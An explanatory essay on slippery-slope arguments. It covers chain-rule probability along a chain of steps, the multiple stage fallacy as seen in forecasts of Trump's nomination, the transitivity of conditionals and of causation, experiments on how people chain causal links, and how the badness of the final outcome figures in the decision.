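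One step can also lead to a better one. LaFollette accepts that what we do now shapes our habits and institutions, and so affects what we do later, but he argues that good habits form in the same way as bad ones. Someone who begins by keeping small promises may find it easier to keep large ones. A school that allows a resit after a fire alarm might become careless about deadlines, but its teachers might also get used to listening to students' reasons and become better at judging them. Refusing can become a habit too, and a school that turns down every request for fear of the next one may end up turning down students who plainly deserve a second chance.

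## How the probability of the last outcome falls along the chain

Even when something drives every step, each step usually remains uncertain, so a long chain has many places to stop. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that events will follow the whole path. In the resit example, students who get one resit (A) may demand to resit every assignment (B), and grades may then come to mean nothing (C). For this path the rule is:

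P(B and C | A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A, B)

The last term is the probability of C if both A and B happen. Suppose 30 of every 100 schools that allow a resit face the wider demand, and grades lose their meaning in 6 of those 30. Then P(B|A) is 0.3, P(C|A, B) is 0.2, and 6 in 100 schools reach C through B.

A longer chain adds a term for each link. With two middle steps, B1 and B2, the rule becomes:

P(B1, B2 and C | A) = P(B1|A) × P(B2|A, B1) × P(C|A, B1, B2)

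No term can exceed 1, so a further link can never raise the product, and it nearly always lowers it. If every link has the same probability, the chance of completing the path is:

| Probability of each link | 1 link | 3 links | 5 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

A listener who finds each of five steps fairly believable, at 0.7, should expect the whole sequence only about one time in six.

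Textbooks often use this arithmetic against slippery-slope arguments. LibreTexts' *Slippery Slope Fallacy* gives the example of a warning that cigarettes lead to cigars, then marijuana, then cocaine and heroin, and finally to lying unconscious under a bridge. It calculates that three links at 80% each give only about a 50% chance of reaching the end. But a 50% chance of that outcome would be an excellent reason not to smoke. The warning fails because the real probabilities of the links are far below 80%.

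The product also can't exceed its smallest term. As Critical Thinker Academy's *Slippery Slope* puts it, the weakest link sets an upper limit on the strength of the chain. A critic who can show that one link has a probability of 0.05 can therefore ignore the others, at least for that path.

Counting the links is a less reliable test, because the number depends partly on how finely the speaker divides the slope. Fallacy Files' *Slippery Slope* describes the strength of such an argument as inversely proportional to the number of steps. But suppose a link has a probability of 0.5, and we then notice an intermediate stage that events must pass through. The probabilities of the two shorter links must still multiply to 0.5, so each is about 0.71 if they are equal. If describing the extra stage lowered the overall probability, the opponents of three-person babies, whom Walton asked to fill in their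 missing steps, would weaken their case with every step they supplied.

### Each link depends on the earlier ones

Each probability multiplied along the chain must be the probability of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. People often use the probability the step would have on its own instead, and the error can be large.

Suppose half of all head teachers are lenient and grant nine requests in ten, while the other half are strict and grant one in ten. A school appoints a head whom nobody knows. The chance that this head will grant any particular request is 0.5. Once the head grants the first request, the staff have good reason to think the head is lenient, so the chance of a second concession rises to 0.82. After two concessions, the chance of a third is 0.89. The probability of five concessions in a row is about 0.30, more than nine times the 0.03 that comes from multiplying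 five 0.5s together.

In this example, the early concessions only reveal what the head was like from the start, without changing the head. If something like precedent or falling cost also drives the chain, the later links may be even stronger.

Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely, for instance by making people wary. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* distinguishes a slippery-slope argument from the slide it predicts, and notes that a persuasive argument may prevent the slide. People may refuse the first step, but Volokh thinks awareness of the danger may also prevent the last step after the first has been taken. He has heard people who mostly disagree with the American Civil Liberties Union say they are glad it exists, because its vigilance helps to keep sensible regulations from growing into broad prohibitions. The probability of a later step may therefore depend on whether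 people are still watching for it.

### Other routes to the last outcome

The chain rule gives the probability of one path, but the last outcome may arrive by another. Grades could lose their meaning even if students never demand more resits. For example, teachers might start marking generously so that nobody needs to ask for one. The full probability of C given A has to include the cases where B doesn't happen:

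P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A, B) + P(not B|A) × P(C|A, not B)

Suppose that when students don't make the wider demand, the chance that grades lose their meaning is 0.01. Then:

P(C|A) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.06 + 0.007 = 0.067

The path through B contributes 0.06 to P(C|A), and everything else contributes 0.007. Other routes can only add to the total, so the product for a single path is a lower bound on P(C|A). Critical Thinker Academy overlooks this when it treats the product as the probability of the last event given the first.

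In the resit example the bound is close to the true figure, but this isn't always so. If generous marking were a serious danger, so that P(C|A, not B) were 0.2 instead of 0.01, P(C|A) would rise to 0.20. The colleague's story about endless demands would then account for less than a third of the risk, and a critic who correctly called the story unlikely could still underestimate the danger. A high product shows that C is likely, but a low one doesn't show that C is unlikely until someone has looked for other routes to C.

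### The difference made by the first step

The school also needs to know what will happen if it refuses. Suppose that P(C|not A), the chance that grades will lose their meaning without the resit, is 0.01. The difference made by the first step is then:

P(C|A) − P(C|not A) = 0.067 − 0.01 = 0.057

Out of a thousand schools like this one, about 67 would end up with meaningless grades if they all allowed the resit, compared with about 10 if they all refused. Allowing it therefore accounts for about 57 of the 67, and the other 10 would have had the problem anyway.

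P(C|A) can mislead when C is likely even without A. At a second school, where grades have been losing their value for years, the probability of C is 0.90 with the resit and 0.89 without it. A teacher there could truthfully warn that if the school allows the resit, its grades will very probably end up meaning nothing. But refusing would reduce the risk by only one percentage point, compared with nearly six at the first school, so the second school has less reason to refuse even though C is more likely there. Anyone who multiplies the badness of C by a probability to decide about A should therefore use the difference between the two probabilities rather than P(C|A), unless refusing A would prevent C altogether.

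The same figures can sound very different depending on how a speaker presents them. At the first school, the resit makes the last outcome nearly seven times as likely and leaves a 93% chance that the outcome never happens. Both statements are true, but neither gives the increase in probability, which is 0.057.

The two probabilities must also describe the same school making two different choices. Comparing schools that allow resits with schools that don't can mislead, because the first group may have more lenient heads. A head who grants one resit is more likely to make further concessions, but persuading that head to refuse would not make them strict. P(C|not A) can be hard to estimate even in hindsight. American employment law banned discrimination by race, sex and religion in 1964, by age in 1967 and by disability in 1990, and Volokh finds it hard to imagine the later bans without the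 first. This implies a low P(C|not A), which may well be right, but the estimate depends on imagining what would have happened without the 1964 ban.

The difference is negative if refusing A makes C more likely than allowing A does. If refusing the resit made students campaign against grades and raised P(C|not A) to 0.1, the difference would be 0.067 − 0.1, or −0.033, and the colleague's fear for the grades would be a reason to allow the resit.

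### The multiple stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can make a real danger look negligible. The standard example is from August 2015, when the American statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, which Trump went on to win. Silver's article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed six stages that Trump would have to survive. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives them as the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame, when party leaders might try to stop him. Silver put Trump's chance at each stage at 50% at most. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* gives the product of six such stages as 0.0156.

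Before the contest was over, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a very small number. Yudkowsky objected that this method can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that people don't adjust the later probabilities enough for the earlier successes. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's estimate of 50% for each of the last two implied a 25% chance of passing both, but the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied about 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver had imagined the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a Trump who had already beaten most of his rivals. Even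 people who know they should make this adjustment find it hard, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than experiencing one.

This is a good criticism of the last two stages, but it explains only part of the low forecast. If we replace Silver's combined 25% for those stages with 74% and leave the first four at 50% each, Trump's chance rises only from 1.6% to 4.6%. A much higher figure would also require better odds in the early stages. By March, traders knew how comfortably Trump had passed those stages, whereas anyone forecasting in August had to allow for the possibility that he would barely survive them.

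*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) checks Silver's 2% estimate for Trump by applying it to every candidate. All 17 had to gain attention, withstand scrutiny, do well in the early states and collect delegates. If each had a 2% chance, the total would be only 34%, although one of them had to win. Silver could reply that some of the others had better odds at each stage, but Trump was leading in the polls, so Silver needed a good reason to rate his chances so far below an equal share of 6%.

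Yudkowsky also objects that a listed stage may not be necessary. Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never faced the sixth stage as Silver had imagined it. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam add that failing at one stage need not end a campaign, and Trump did lose Iowa. Treating every stage as necessary is the same mistake as treating a single path as the only route to C.

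His remaining objection is that people are reluctant to say 95% or 99%, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence, and small underestimates compound over many stages. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95%, the chance of completing them all is about 60%. Someone who cautiously puts each at 80% will get about 11%. A critic who wants a low answer can also lower the result by adding stages.

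This could easily happen with the patient in Burgess's example, who becomes tolerant of a drug and needs ever larger doses. Suppose 20 increases separate the first dose from a lethal one. A critic who gives each increase an 80% chance will conclude that the patient has about a 1% chance of reaching the lethal dose. But the same growing tolerance drives every increase. If each is 99% likely once the previous one has happened, the chance of reaching the lethal dose is about 82%.

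Silver's own explanation was less mathematical. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he said that his early forecasts were educated guesses rather than the results of a statistical model, and that there were too few past cases to justify such a low figure. He was right to add that one event is a poor test of a probability, since things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but he still concluded that he had been overconfident. He later suggested that 10 to 12% would have been a better starting estimate. That would still have made Trump a clear underdog in August 2015, but it means the original forecast was too low by a factor of five or six. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, doubts that Silver would have revised the figure if Trump had lost.

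### Replies to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that they can be revived later. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

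In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answers that his figures were conditional. His estimate that the cryonics company would go out of business covered only the cases in which society had not already collapsed. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. He put the chance of reviving the frozen body directly, rather than scanning the brain and simulating it on a computer, at less than 0.1%. He also wasn't looking for reasons to say no, since he had chosen a threshold before doing the calculation and would have signed up if the result had been above it.

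Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and he takes this as a reason to trust such estimates less. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives an example from Kaufman's estimates, which gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make it more likely that somebody would develop the technology for revival. Kaufman also admits that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he cut them down in a later version.

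Other commenters objected to the word "fallacy" because it lets a critic dismiss an estimate for having stages, without finding a mistake in it. They have a point, since the chain rule is a theorem and can't be the error. Kaufman adds that two bad examples, one of which he disputes, don't show whether the method usually helps or harms. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

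### When multiplying is safe

Kaufman's best evidence for the method is that businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 visitors to an online shop put something in the basket, and 50 of those 200 pay. The shop can safely multiply 0.2 by 0.25 and expect 5% of future visitors to buy something, provided its visitors and prices stay much the same. The second share is already conditional because it counts only people who completed the first step. Nobody can pay without using the basket, so there is no other route to a purchase. The shop has also had enough visitors to measure both shares instead of guessing them.

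Few worst-case chain arguments come with figures like these. Without them, it helps to estimate the probability of the last outcome both directly and step by step, then compare the two answers. If they differ widely, at least one is wrong, possibly the step-by-step estimate. In Kaufman's example of a mistake that such checks expose, someone puts the chance of war at 50%, then gives the same chance for war with Russia and for war with China. Unless the two wars could only happen together, the chance of at least one must be more than 50%.

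His example also shows that people can exaggerate a danger by listing many routes to it, which the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* treats as the reverse of the mistake Yudkowsky described. Volokh listed six ways in which gun registration could lead to confiscation. Someone who gave each a modest-sounding 10% chance and treated them as independent would get a 47% chance that at least one would lead to confiscation. At 1% each, the result would be 6%. Few people can reliably tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance of something that has never happened in their country.

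When the probabilities are guesses, multiplying ranges is more honest than multiplying single numbers. If we know only that each of five links has a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, the chance of completing the path is between 0.03 and 0.59. This range is too wide to show whether the path is a remote possibility or more likely than not, and only better evidence about the links can narrow it.

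## Why A need not lead to C even when A leads to B and B leads to C

Good evidence for each link can still mislead if it comes from different cases. The colleague at the school might prove that resits lead to wider demands and that schools facing such demands usually end up with meaningless grades, and still be wrong to conclude that a resit puts the grades at risk. Inferring "A leads to C" from "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" is valid only if "leads to" is transitive. "Taller than" is transitive, since anyone taller than Ben is also taller than everyone shorter than Ben, but "friend of" is not, since people often dislike their friends' friends. "Leads to" has several meanings, and only some of them are transitive.

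### "Would" and J. Edgar Hoover

On the strictest reading, "A leads to B" means that A never happens without B, and chaining is then valid. If every school that allows a resit faces the wider demand, and every school that faces it ends up with meaningless grades, no school can allow a resit and keep its grades meaningful. The Open Logic Project's *Transitivity* notes that chaining also works for the material conditional, the "if... then" of elementary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

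People arguing about a proposal rarely mean anything so strict. They usually mean that B would happen if A did. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, gave an example in which "would" statements do not chain. It concerns J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely anti-communist head of the FBI:

1. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would today be a communist.
2. If Hoover were today a communist, he would be a traitor.
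3. Therefore, if Hoover had been born a Russian, he would be a traitor.

Both premises seem reasonable, but the conclusion does not, because a Russian Hoover would have had no American loyalties to betray. On Stalnaker's theory, we judge a "would" statement by imagining a situation in which its first part is true and everything else stays as close as possible to the way things are. For the second premise, we imagine a communist Hoover who is still an American running the FBI. For the first, we imagine a Hoover who became a communist growing up in the Soviet Union, and the second premise does not cover him.

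Stalnaker adds a more everyday example. "If this match were struck, it would light" may be true even though the match would not light if someone soaked it overnight and then struck it. If "would" statements were transitive, the soaked match would have to light too, because striking a soaked match is a way of striking it.

Some philosophers reply that the Hoover argument changes its assumptions partway through, because the second premise no longer sounds true once we have a Russian Hoover in mind. Cheng (2025), in *Against Counterexamples to Hypothetical Syllogism*, tries to rule out such examples as equivocations, without claiming to settle whether chaining is always valid. This dispute matters to logicians but makes little difference to someone listening to a worst-case chain argument, because two premises that each sound true have failed to support the conclusion whether the form is invalid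 or the speaker has equivocated.

The remedy is again to keep the first step in place in the second premise, which becomes "If Hoover had been born a Russian and were a communist, he would be a traitor." This is plainly false, so the argument no longer seems convincing. When "if A, then B would happen" and "if A and B, then C would happen" are both true, "if A, then C would happen" follows, even in Stalnaker's logic.

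The resit argument needs the same rewording. "If students demanded to resit every assignment, grades would mean nothing" may sound right because we picture a school with no reason to refuse. The colleague has to defend a narrower claim, that grades would mean nothing if this school allowed one resit after a fire alarm and students then demanded to resit everything. That is harder to believe, because the school could refuse the other resits on the grounds that no alarm had interrupted those assignments.

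### Strong links in a chain that goes nowhere

Chaining can also fail when "leads to" means "usually leads to" or "makes more likely". Suppose that 10 of 1,000 schools allow resits under a written rule (A). All 10 face a demand to resit everything (B), and so do 90 schools without a written rule, where students have long been able to haggle over their marks. Grades lose their meaning (C) only at those 90 schools.

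| Type of school | Number | Face the wider demand (B) | Grades lose their meaning (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resits under a written rule (A) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| No rule, marks open to haggling | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| All others | 900 | 0 | 0 |

Every school that allows resits faces the wider demand, so P(B|A) = 1. Of the 100 schools that face it, 90 end up with meaningless grades, so P(C|B) = 0.9. But no school that allows resits ends up with meaningless grades, so P(C|A) = 0, perhaps because a school with a written rule can refuse any request that the rule does not cover. Multiplying the first two figures wrongly gives 0.9 because it uses P(C|B) where the chain rule uses P(C|A, B), which is 0 here.

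The chain also fails if "leads to" means "makes more likely". Among the 990 schools without the rule, 90 face the wider demand, so A raises the probability of B from about 0.09 to 1. B raises the probability of C from 0 to 0.9. Yet C is less likely with A than without it, with a probability of 0 rather than about 0.09.

Something similar can happen when researchers combine claims from interviews. Causal Map's *transitivity trap* (2025) quotes an example in which a pig farmer says he had more cash after getting compensation for pig diseases, and a wheat farmer says he bought more seed after having more cash. It would be a mistake to infer that compensation for pig diseases leads people to buy seed, because pig farmers may not spend extra cash the way wheat farmers do.

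### The Markov condition

In the example of the 1,000 schools, learning about A still changes our estimate of C after we know about B. Among schools that face the wider demand, the chance of meaningless grades is 0 with the written rule and 1 without it. The Markov condition rules this out by assuming that once we know whether B happened, learning whether A happened doesn't change our estimate of C.

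In *A Transitivity Heuristic of Probabilistic Causal Reasoning*, von Sydow, Meder and Hagmayer (2009) use smoking to illustrate an ordinary chain. Smoking puts tar in the lungs, and tar is linked to cancer. If smoking and cancer were connected only through tar, two people with the same amount of tar in their lungs would have the same risk of cancer whether or not they smoked. We could then study the effect of smoking on tar in one group and the effect of tar on cancer in another, and combine the results.

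When the condition holds, we can drop A from the second link:

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + P(not B|A) × P(C|not B)

The same formula gives P(C|not A) if we replace A with "not A" throughout. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

P(C|A) − P(C|not A) = [P(B|A) − P(B|not A)] × [P(C|B) − P(C|not B)]

The difference A makes to C is therefore the difference A makes to B multiplied by the difference B makes to C. In the resit example, suppose students never make the wider demand unless the school has allowed a resit. The resit then raises the probability of the demand from 0 to 0.3. The demand raises the probability of meaningless grades from 0.01 to 0.2, a difference of 0.19. The product of the two differences is 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.057, which matches the earlier figure.

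The condition does hold in that example. Any school facing the demand must have allowed a resit, so knowing about the resit adds no information. Where there is no demand, the chance of meaningless grades is 0.01 with or without a resit. For the 1,000 schools, the same formula would give a difference of about +0.82, but the true difference is about −0.09.

If the probability of C depends only on whether B happens, and not also on A (the Markov condition), then "makes more likely" is transitive. The amount by which A raises the probability of C is the amount by which A raises the probability of B, multiplied by the amount by which B raises the probability of C. If both amounts are positive, so is their product, though it tends to shrink with each added link. "Usually leads to" is still not transitive. If B follows A 60% of the time, C follows B 60% of the time and C never happens without B,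 then C follows A only 36% of the time.

Many real chains don't meet the condition. If we don't know whether the head teacher is lenient or strict, the first concession helps us predict the third even after we know about the second. The condition also fails if A can bring about C without B, as when a resit encourages teachers to mark generously.

Philosophers disagree about whether the condition must hold for real causes. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have defended it as a general feature of causation, while Nancy Cartwright has argued that their proofs fail. But *Betting on Transitivity in an Economic Setting* (Hebbelmann and von Sydow, 2014) points out that even strict defenders accept that it can fail for the categories people use, because one category may lump together cases that behave differently. For example, dividing "schools facing the wider demand" into those with and without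 a written rule would show that the second link holds for only one group. A critic of a worst-case chain can therefore ask whether the cases behind the second link resemble the ones that A would produce.

### People infer a link that the data do not show

Von Sydow and colleagues tested whether people notice when a chain breaks the Markov condition. They asked students to imagine studying microbes that develop in three phases. The students saw 40 microbes, drawn as circles of various sizes and shades of grey, and learned which ones produced substance A in the first phase, B in the second and C in the third.

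The researchers sorted the microbes by drawing a line through the range of sizes and shades. Those on one side produced A. For B they rotated the line partway, and for C they rotated it further, until it was at right angles to its original position. Three-quarters of the microbes that produced A went on to produce B, and three-quarters of those that produced B went on to produce C. But only half of the microbes that produced A produced C, the same proportion as among those that did not produce A. Producing A therefore made a microbe no more or less likely to produce C.

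The students rated the relation between A and C on a scale from −100 to +100, where 0 meant no relation. Anyone who chained the two links under the Markov condition would answer about +24. A control group never saw the middle phase. The researchers ran the experiment three times with different students, about 30 in each group, and made the contrary evidence easier to see each time.

| Experiment | Evidence available to the chain group | Chain group | Control group |
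|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and last phases never shown together | +25 | −12 |
| 2 | All phases shown together, then removed before the rating | +26 | −10 |
| 3 | All phases still in view during the rating | +17 | −9 |

In the third experiment, the students could have checked their answer against the sheets in front of them. Most people would not count circles unless they suspected something was wrong, so the result may reflect a reasonable shortcut as much as a failure to reason. But the shortcut gave the wrong answer, and the control group did better with less information.

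Hebbelmann and von Sydow then offered people money for accurate judgments. Their 84 participants saw which of four events happened to each of nearly 200 invented companies: buying shares in another company, rising on a performance index, winning praise from *The Economist* and gaining in market value. Each event made the next more likely, but companies that bought shares were less likely to gain in market value. Participants who had attended only to neighbouring events rated the relation between the first and last events at +36 on the same scale, while those who had attended only to the first and last events rated it at −28.

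The participants then saw whether one more company had bought shares, and divided 100 cents between a rise and a fall in its value. Those who had studied only the separate links put an average of 32 cents on the more likely outcome, compared with 67 cents for those who had studied only the two ends. A third group, which had studied both, put 52 cents on it, close to an even split. In a second experiment, people bet repeatedly and saw the results, but the group that studied both still put only 53 points out of 100 on the more likely outcome. The researchers acknowledge that some of these people may have been confused. Even so, thinking about the separate links made it harder to learn how the whole chain behaved.

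### Chains that people refuse to join

People also make the opposite judgment, denying that A causes C when both links are strong. Johnson and Ahn (2015) found in *Causal networks or causal islands?* that people readily joined exercising, becoming thirsty and drinking water into one chain. They were much less willing to say that having sex causes nausea, although they agreed that sex causes pregnancy and pregnancy causes nausea. A handbook chapter, *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017), describes another example, in which Brad drinks a glass of wine, falls asleep and dreams. People accepted each link but denied that the wine made him dream.

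The links in the rejected chains were as strong as those in the accepted ones, and the rejected chains satisfied the Markov condition, so neither weak links nor a violation of that condition explains the rejections. Johnson and Ahn conclude that people store causal knowledge in separate clusters. Exercise, thirst and drinking water belong to one cluster, while wine making people sleepy and sleep bringing dreams belong to two. If this is right, how natural a chain feels is a poor guide to whether it holds. A listener may dismiss a real danger because its steps come from different subjects, such as tax law and medicine.

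Many worst-case chains include a step where somebody makes a decision, and this can also affect whether people link the first step to the last. Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, showed 139 people data from an invented gym class in which one sex received higher grades. The participants first rated how appropriate it was to call a pupil's sex crucial for the grade. Some then learned that the favoured sex had more muscular or more flexible bodies, and others learned that the teacher liked those pupils better. When they rated the statement again, ratings fell more among those who had heard about the teacher, even though the figures linking sex to grades were the same.

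A second experiment, with 201 people, found that a human choice did not have this effect by itself, but a spiteful choice did. In its scenario, a red light came on when heavy passengers sat on a funfair swing, and they had to get off. People rated weight as about equally crucial whether a built-in scale triggered the light or an operator pressed a button because he judged the passenger too heavy to ride safely. When the operator pressed it because he enjoyed embarrassing heavy people, the rating fell as much as it did when the light came on at random and matched the passengers' weight only by coincidence. The effects in both experiments were fairly small.

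These participants were judging what explains an outcome, not how likely it is, and they did not think the spiteful operator made weight a poor predictor of the light. This matters when a speaker warns that a new power will let a future official abuse it. We may be right to blame the official rather than the people who created the power, but that is no reason to think the abuse less likely.

### Whether causation itself is transitive

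The American philosopher David Lewis held that causation is always transitive. On his theory, one event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. An event causes another if a chain of such dependence connects them, even if the last event does not depend directly on the first. Two chains joined end to end make a longer chain, so causation is transitive by definition.

*The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) illustrates Lewis's reason for defining it this way with the example of a trainee assassin. The trainee shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot clearly causes the death, but the victim would have died without it. Lewis could still connect the shot to the death through the bullet in flight. Without the shot, that bullet would not have been in flight.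 By the time it was, the supervisor had held her fire, so without the bullet the victim would have lived.

Hitchcock argues that the same definition gives the wrong answer in other cases. In one, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking, but few people would say that the boulder caused him to survive. In another, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on his right hand, so he uses his left to press the button that sets off a bomb. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and pressing the button with that hand caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion.

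Hitchcock explains the assassin case without assuming transitivity. If the trainee had not fired and the supervisor had still held her fire, the victim would have lived, which is enough to make the trainee's shot a cause. No similar test makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival or the bite a cause of the explosion. Hitchcock's theory seems better than Lewis's because it agrees with ordinary judgment in all three cases, while Lewis has to call the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival.

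Both of Hitchcock's counterexamples have close parallels in worst-case chain arguments. A first step can act like the boulder, by alarming people into taking precautions, or like the dog bite, by changing only how C comes about. At the school where grades were already losing their value, a resit might determine whether they collapse through endless resits or generous marking, but make almost no difference to whether they collapse. The school can decide about the resit without settling whether it would count as a cause of the collapse.

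Lawyers and philosophers have also suggested that causation can weaken along a chain. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2018) with *Regina v. Faulkner*, an 1877 Irish case. In their telling, a lit match on a ship ignites a cask of rum, the fire destroys the ship, the insurers at Lloyd's suffer a heavy loss, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. His widow sues, and the court rules that the match did not cause his death in the legal sense.

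The real case involved no widow's claim. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Regina v. Cunningham*, a sailor named Robert Faulkner went into the hold of the *Zemindar* to steal rum, lit a match to see what he was doing and accidentally burned the ship. A jury convicted him of arson after the judge told them that his intention to steal was enough. The appeal court overturned the conviction. In the extracts in Justia's *Regina v. Faulkner*, one judge rejects the idea that a thief is criminally responsible for every result of the theft, "even though it was not a probable consequence of his act". The judges did not doubt that Faulkner's match had caused the fire, but were concerned with what he had intended or foreseen.

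The invented version still works as a thought experiment. On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, a cause is weaker the more unusual the circumstances it needs to produce its effect. For the match to lead to the suicide, there must be rum nearby, other flammable material, a policy with Lloyd's and an executive who is already unstable. The financial loss needs only the unstable executive, so it is a stronger cause of his death than the match. A long chain may hardly weaken at all if each link needs only ordinary conditions, because the number of links does not matter in itself.

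The same idea can explain why a later person's wrongdoing may make an earlier person less of a cause. If Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob's cigarette ignites it, the law treats Anne as a cause of the fire when Bob dropped the cigarette carelessly, but not when he threw it in out of malice. Halpern and Hitchcock explain this by treating malice as more abnormal than carelessness, which fits how people judged the spiteful funfair operator.

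The weakness of the account is that its result can change with someone's judgment of what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock treat the rum, the other flammable material and the insurance as unusual. But the *Zemindar* was carrying rum, sugar and cotton, and insuring a ship is ordinary. If we treat all of these as normal, only the executive's state of mind remains unusual, and both the match and the financial loss depend on it. The match is then as strong a cause of his death as the loss, even though it is three links further back.

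## How much the badness of the last outcome can justify

Someone can be right that A will lead to C and still be wrong to oppose A, because C may be good. The claim that C is bad therefore needs its own defence, which speakers rarely give.

LaFollette takes his clearest examples from American history. In a debate on slavery published in 1846, the preacher N. L. Rice opposed freeing enslaved people because a black man might then become governor, and other black men might sit in the legislature and the courts. LaFollette grew up in Nashville when black people had to ride at the back of the bus and drink from separate water fountains. He regularly heard that even small changes to these rules would end with black men wanting to marry white people's daughters and sisters.

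Both predictions came true. Black Americans have held all the offices Rice listed, which would have been impossible under slavery, and interracial marriage has been legal throughout the United States since 1967. The link premise was about as true as it ever is, and the arguments failed because the last outcomes were improvements. LaFollette adds that people used slippery-slope arguments against equal rights for women, public education and the forty-hour week. Taylor's spoof of Wollstonecraft fits this pattern less well, because women gained the rights he mocked but many people still reject rights for animals.

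Denying the link would have been a poor reply to these arguments. A reformer who promised that mixed buses would never lead to mixed marriages would have made a false prediction and seemed to agree that mixed marriages were bad.

Rice supported his badness premise by saying that the new officials would be "wholly ignorant of the principles of law and government". But many slave states banned teaching enslaved people to read, so any such ignorance was partly a product of slavery and could end with it. Rice judged C as if the conditions that A would remove were still in place.

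Existing opinion can't settle the matter either. LaFollette observes that people mostly use slippery-slope arguments to defend accepted morals against a critic. If the critic has given reasons for thinking those morals mistaken, restating the morals doesn't answer those reasons.

In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman consider a related complaint, which they call the presentism objection. If people choose C one day, they will presumably think it desirable, so why should today's opinion count for more than theirs? Rizzo and Whitman reply that A may create bad circumstances in which C becomes the sensible choice, and that we can have standards for judging which future values would be better. Both replies seem right, but the second needs some way to tell improvement from corruption. The murderous Gandhi at the end of Alexander's story approves of what he has become, but we can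 ignore his approval because a pill produced it. White Americans who came to accept black judges had been able to see black judges at work. So it matters whether A would change people's minds by teaching them something or in a way that would work equally well if their new views were wrong.

A bad outcome can also be a side effect of a process that does more good than harm. Van der Burg's *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton* (1993) gives the example of informed consent, the doctrine that patients must understand and agree to their treatment. Its growing acceptance may be a symptom of growing respect for people's autonomy, and the same process might make people more willing to accept infanticide. Even someone appalled by that prospect would have to weigh it against everything else that respect for autonomy has brought. If informed consent is only a symptom, opposing it would not prevent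 infanticide.

Sometimes nobody knows whether C would be bad. *Slippery Slope Arguments against PGD*, from the German bioethics centre DRZE, discusses the genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Critics fear that parents will move from avoiding disease to selecting for performance, which could make society more unequal. But the worst-off might gain from a richer economy and higher social spending, or lose through competition and low esteem. DRZE concludes that this uncertainty leaves the argument against testing for performance unresolved.

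### The decision rule

If C really is bad, the simplest response to a persuasive slippery-slope argument is to treat A and C as a package and weigh the good against the bad. Rizzo and Whitman point out that people who do this may reasonably go ahead with A and accept the slide as an unpleasant cost. The rule is to avoid A if:

[P(C|A) − P(C|not A)] × loss from C > benefit of A

The left side is the expected loss that A adds. The break-even ratio is 1 divided by the difference in probability. Refusing A is the better choice when the badness of C divided by the benefit of A is greater than this ratio.

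In the resit example, the first step made a difference of 0.057. If the wider demand for resits (B) does no harm in itself, the break-even ratio is 1 ÷ 0.057, or about 17.5. One resit helps some students a little, while meaningless grades (C) would hurt everyone at the school who later applied for a job or a university place. C could easily be more than 17.5 times as bad as the resit is good, so if the probabilities are right, the colleague has a strong argument against an unrestricted resit.

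Suppose the school instead adopts a written limit on resits, which cuts P(B|A) from 0.3 to 0.05. Then:

P(C|A) = 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195

The difference falls to 0.0195 − 0.01 = 0.0095, and the break-even ratio rises to about 105.

| School's situation | Difference made by the resit | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on resits | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| Written limit on resits | 0.0095 | 105 |
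| Grades already losing their value | 0.01 | 100 |

The last row is the school where C is very likely with or without the resit.

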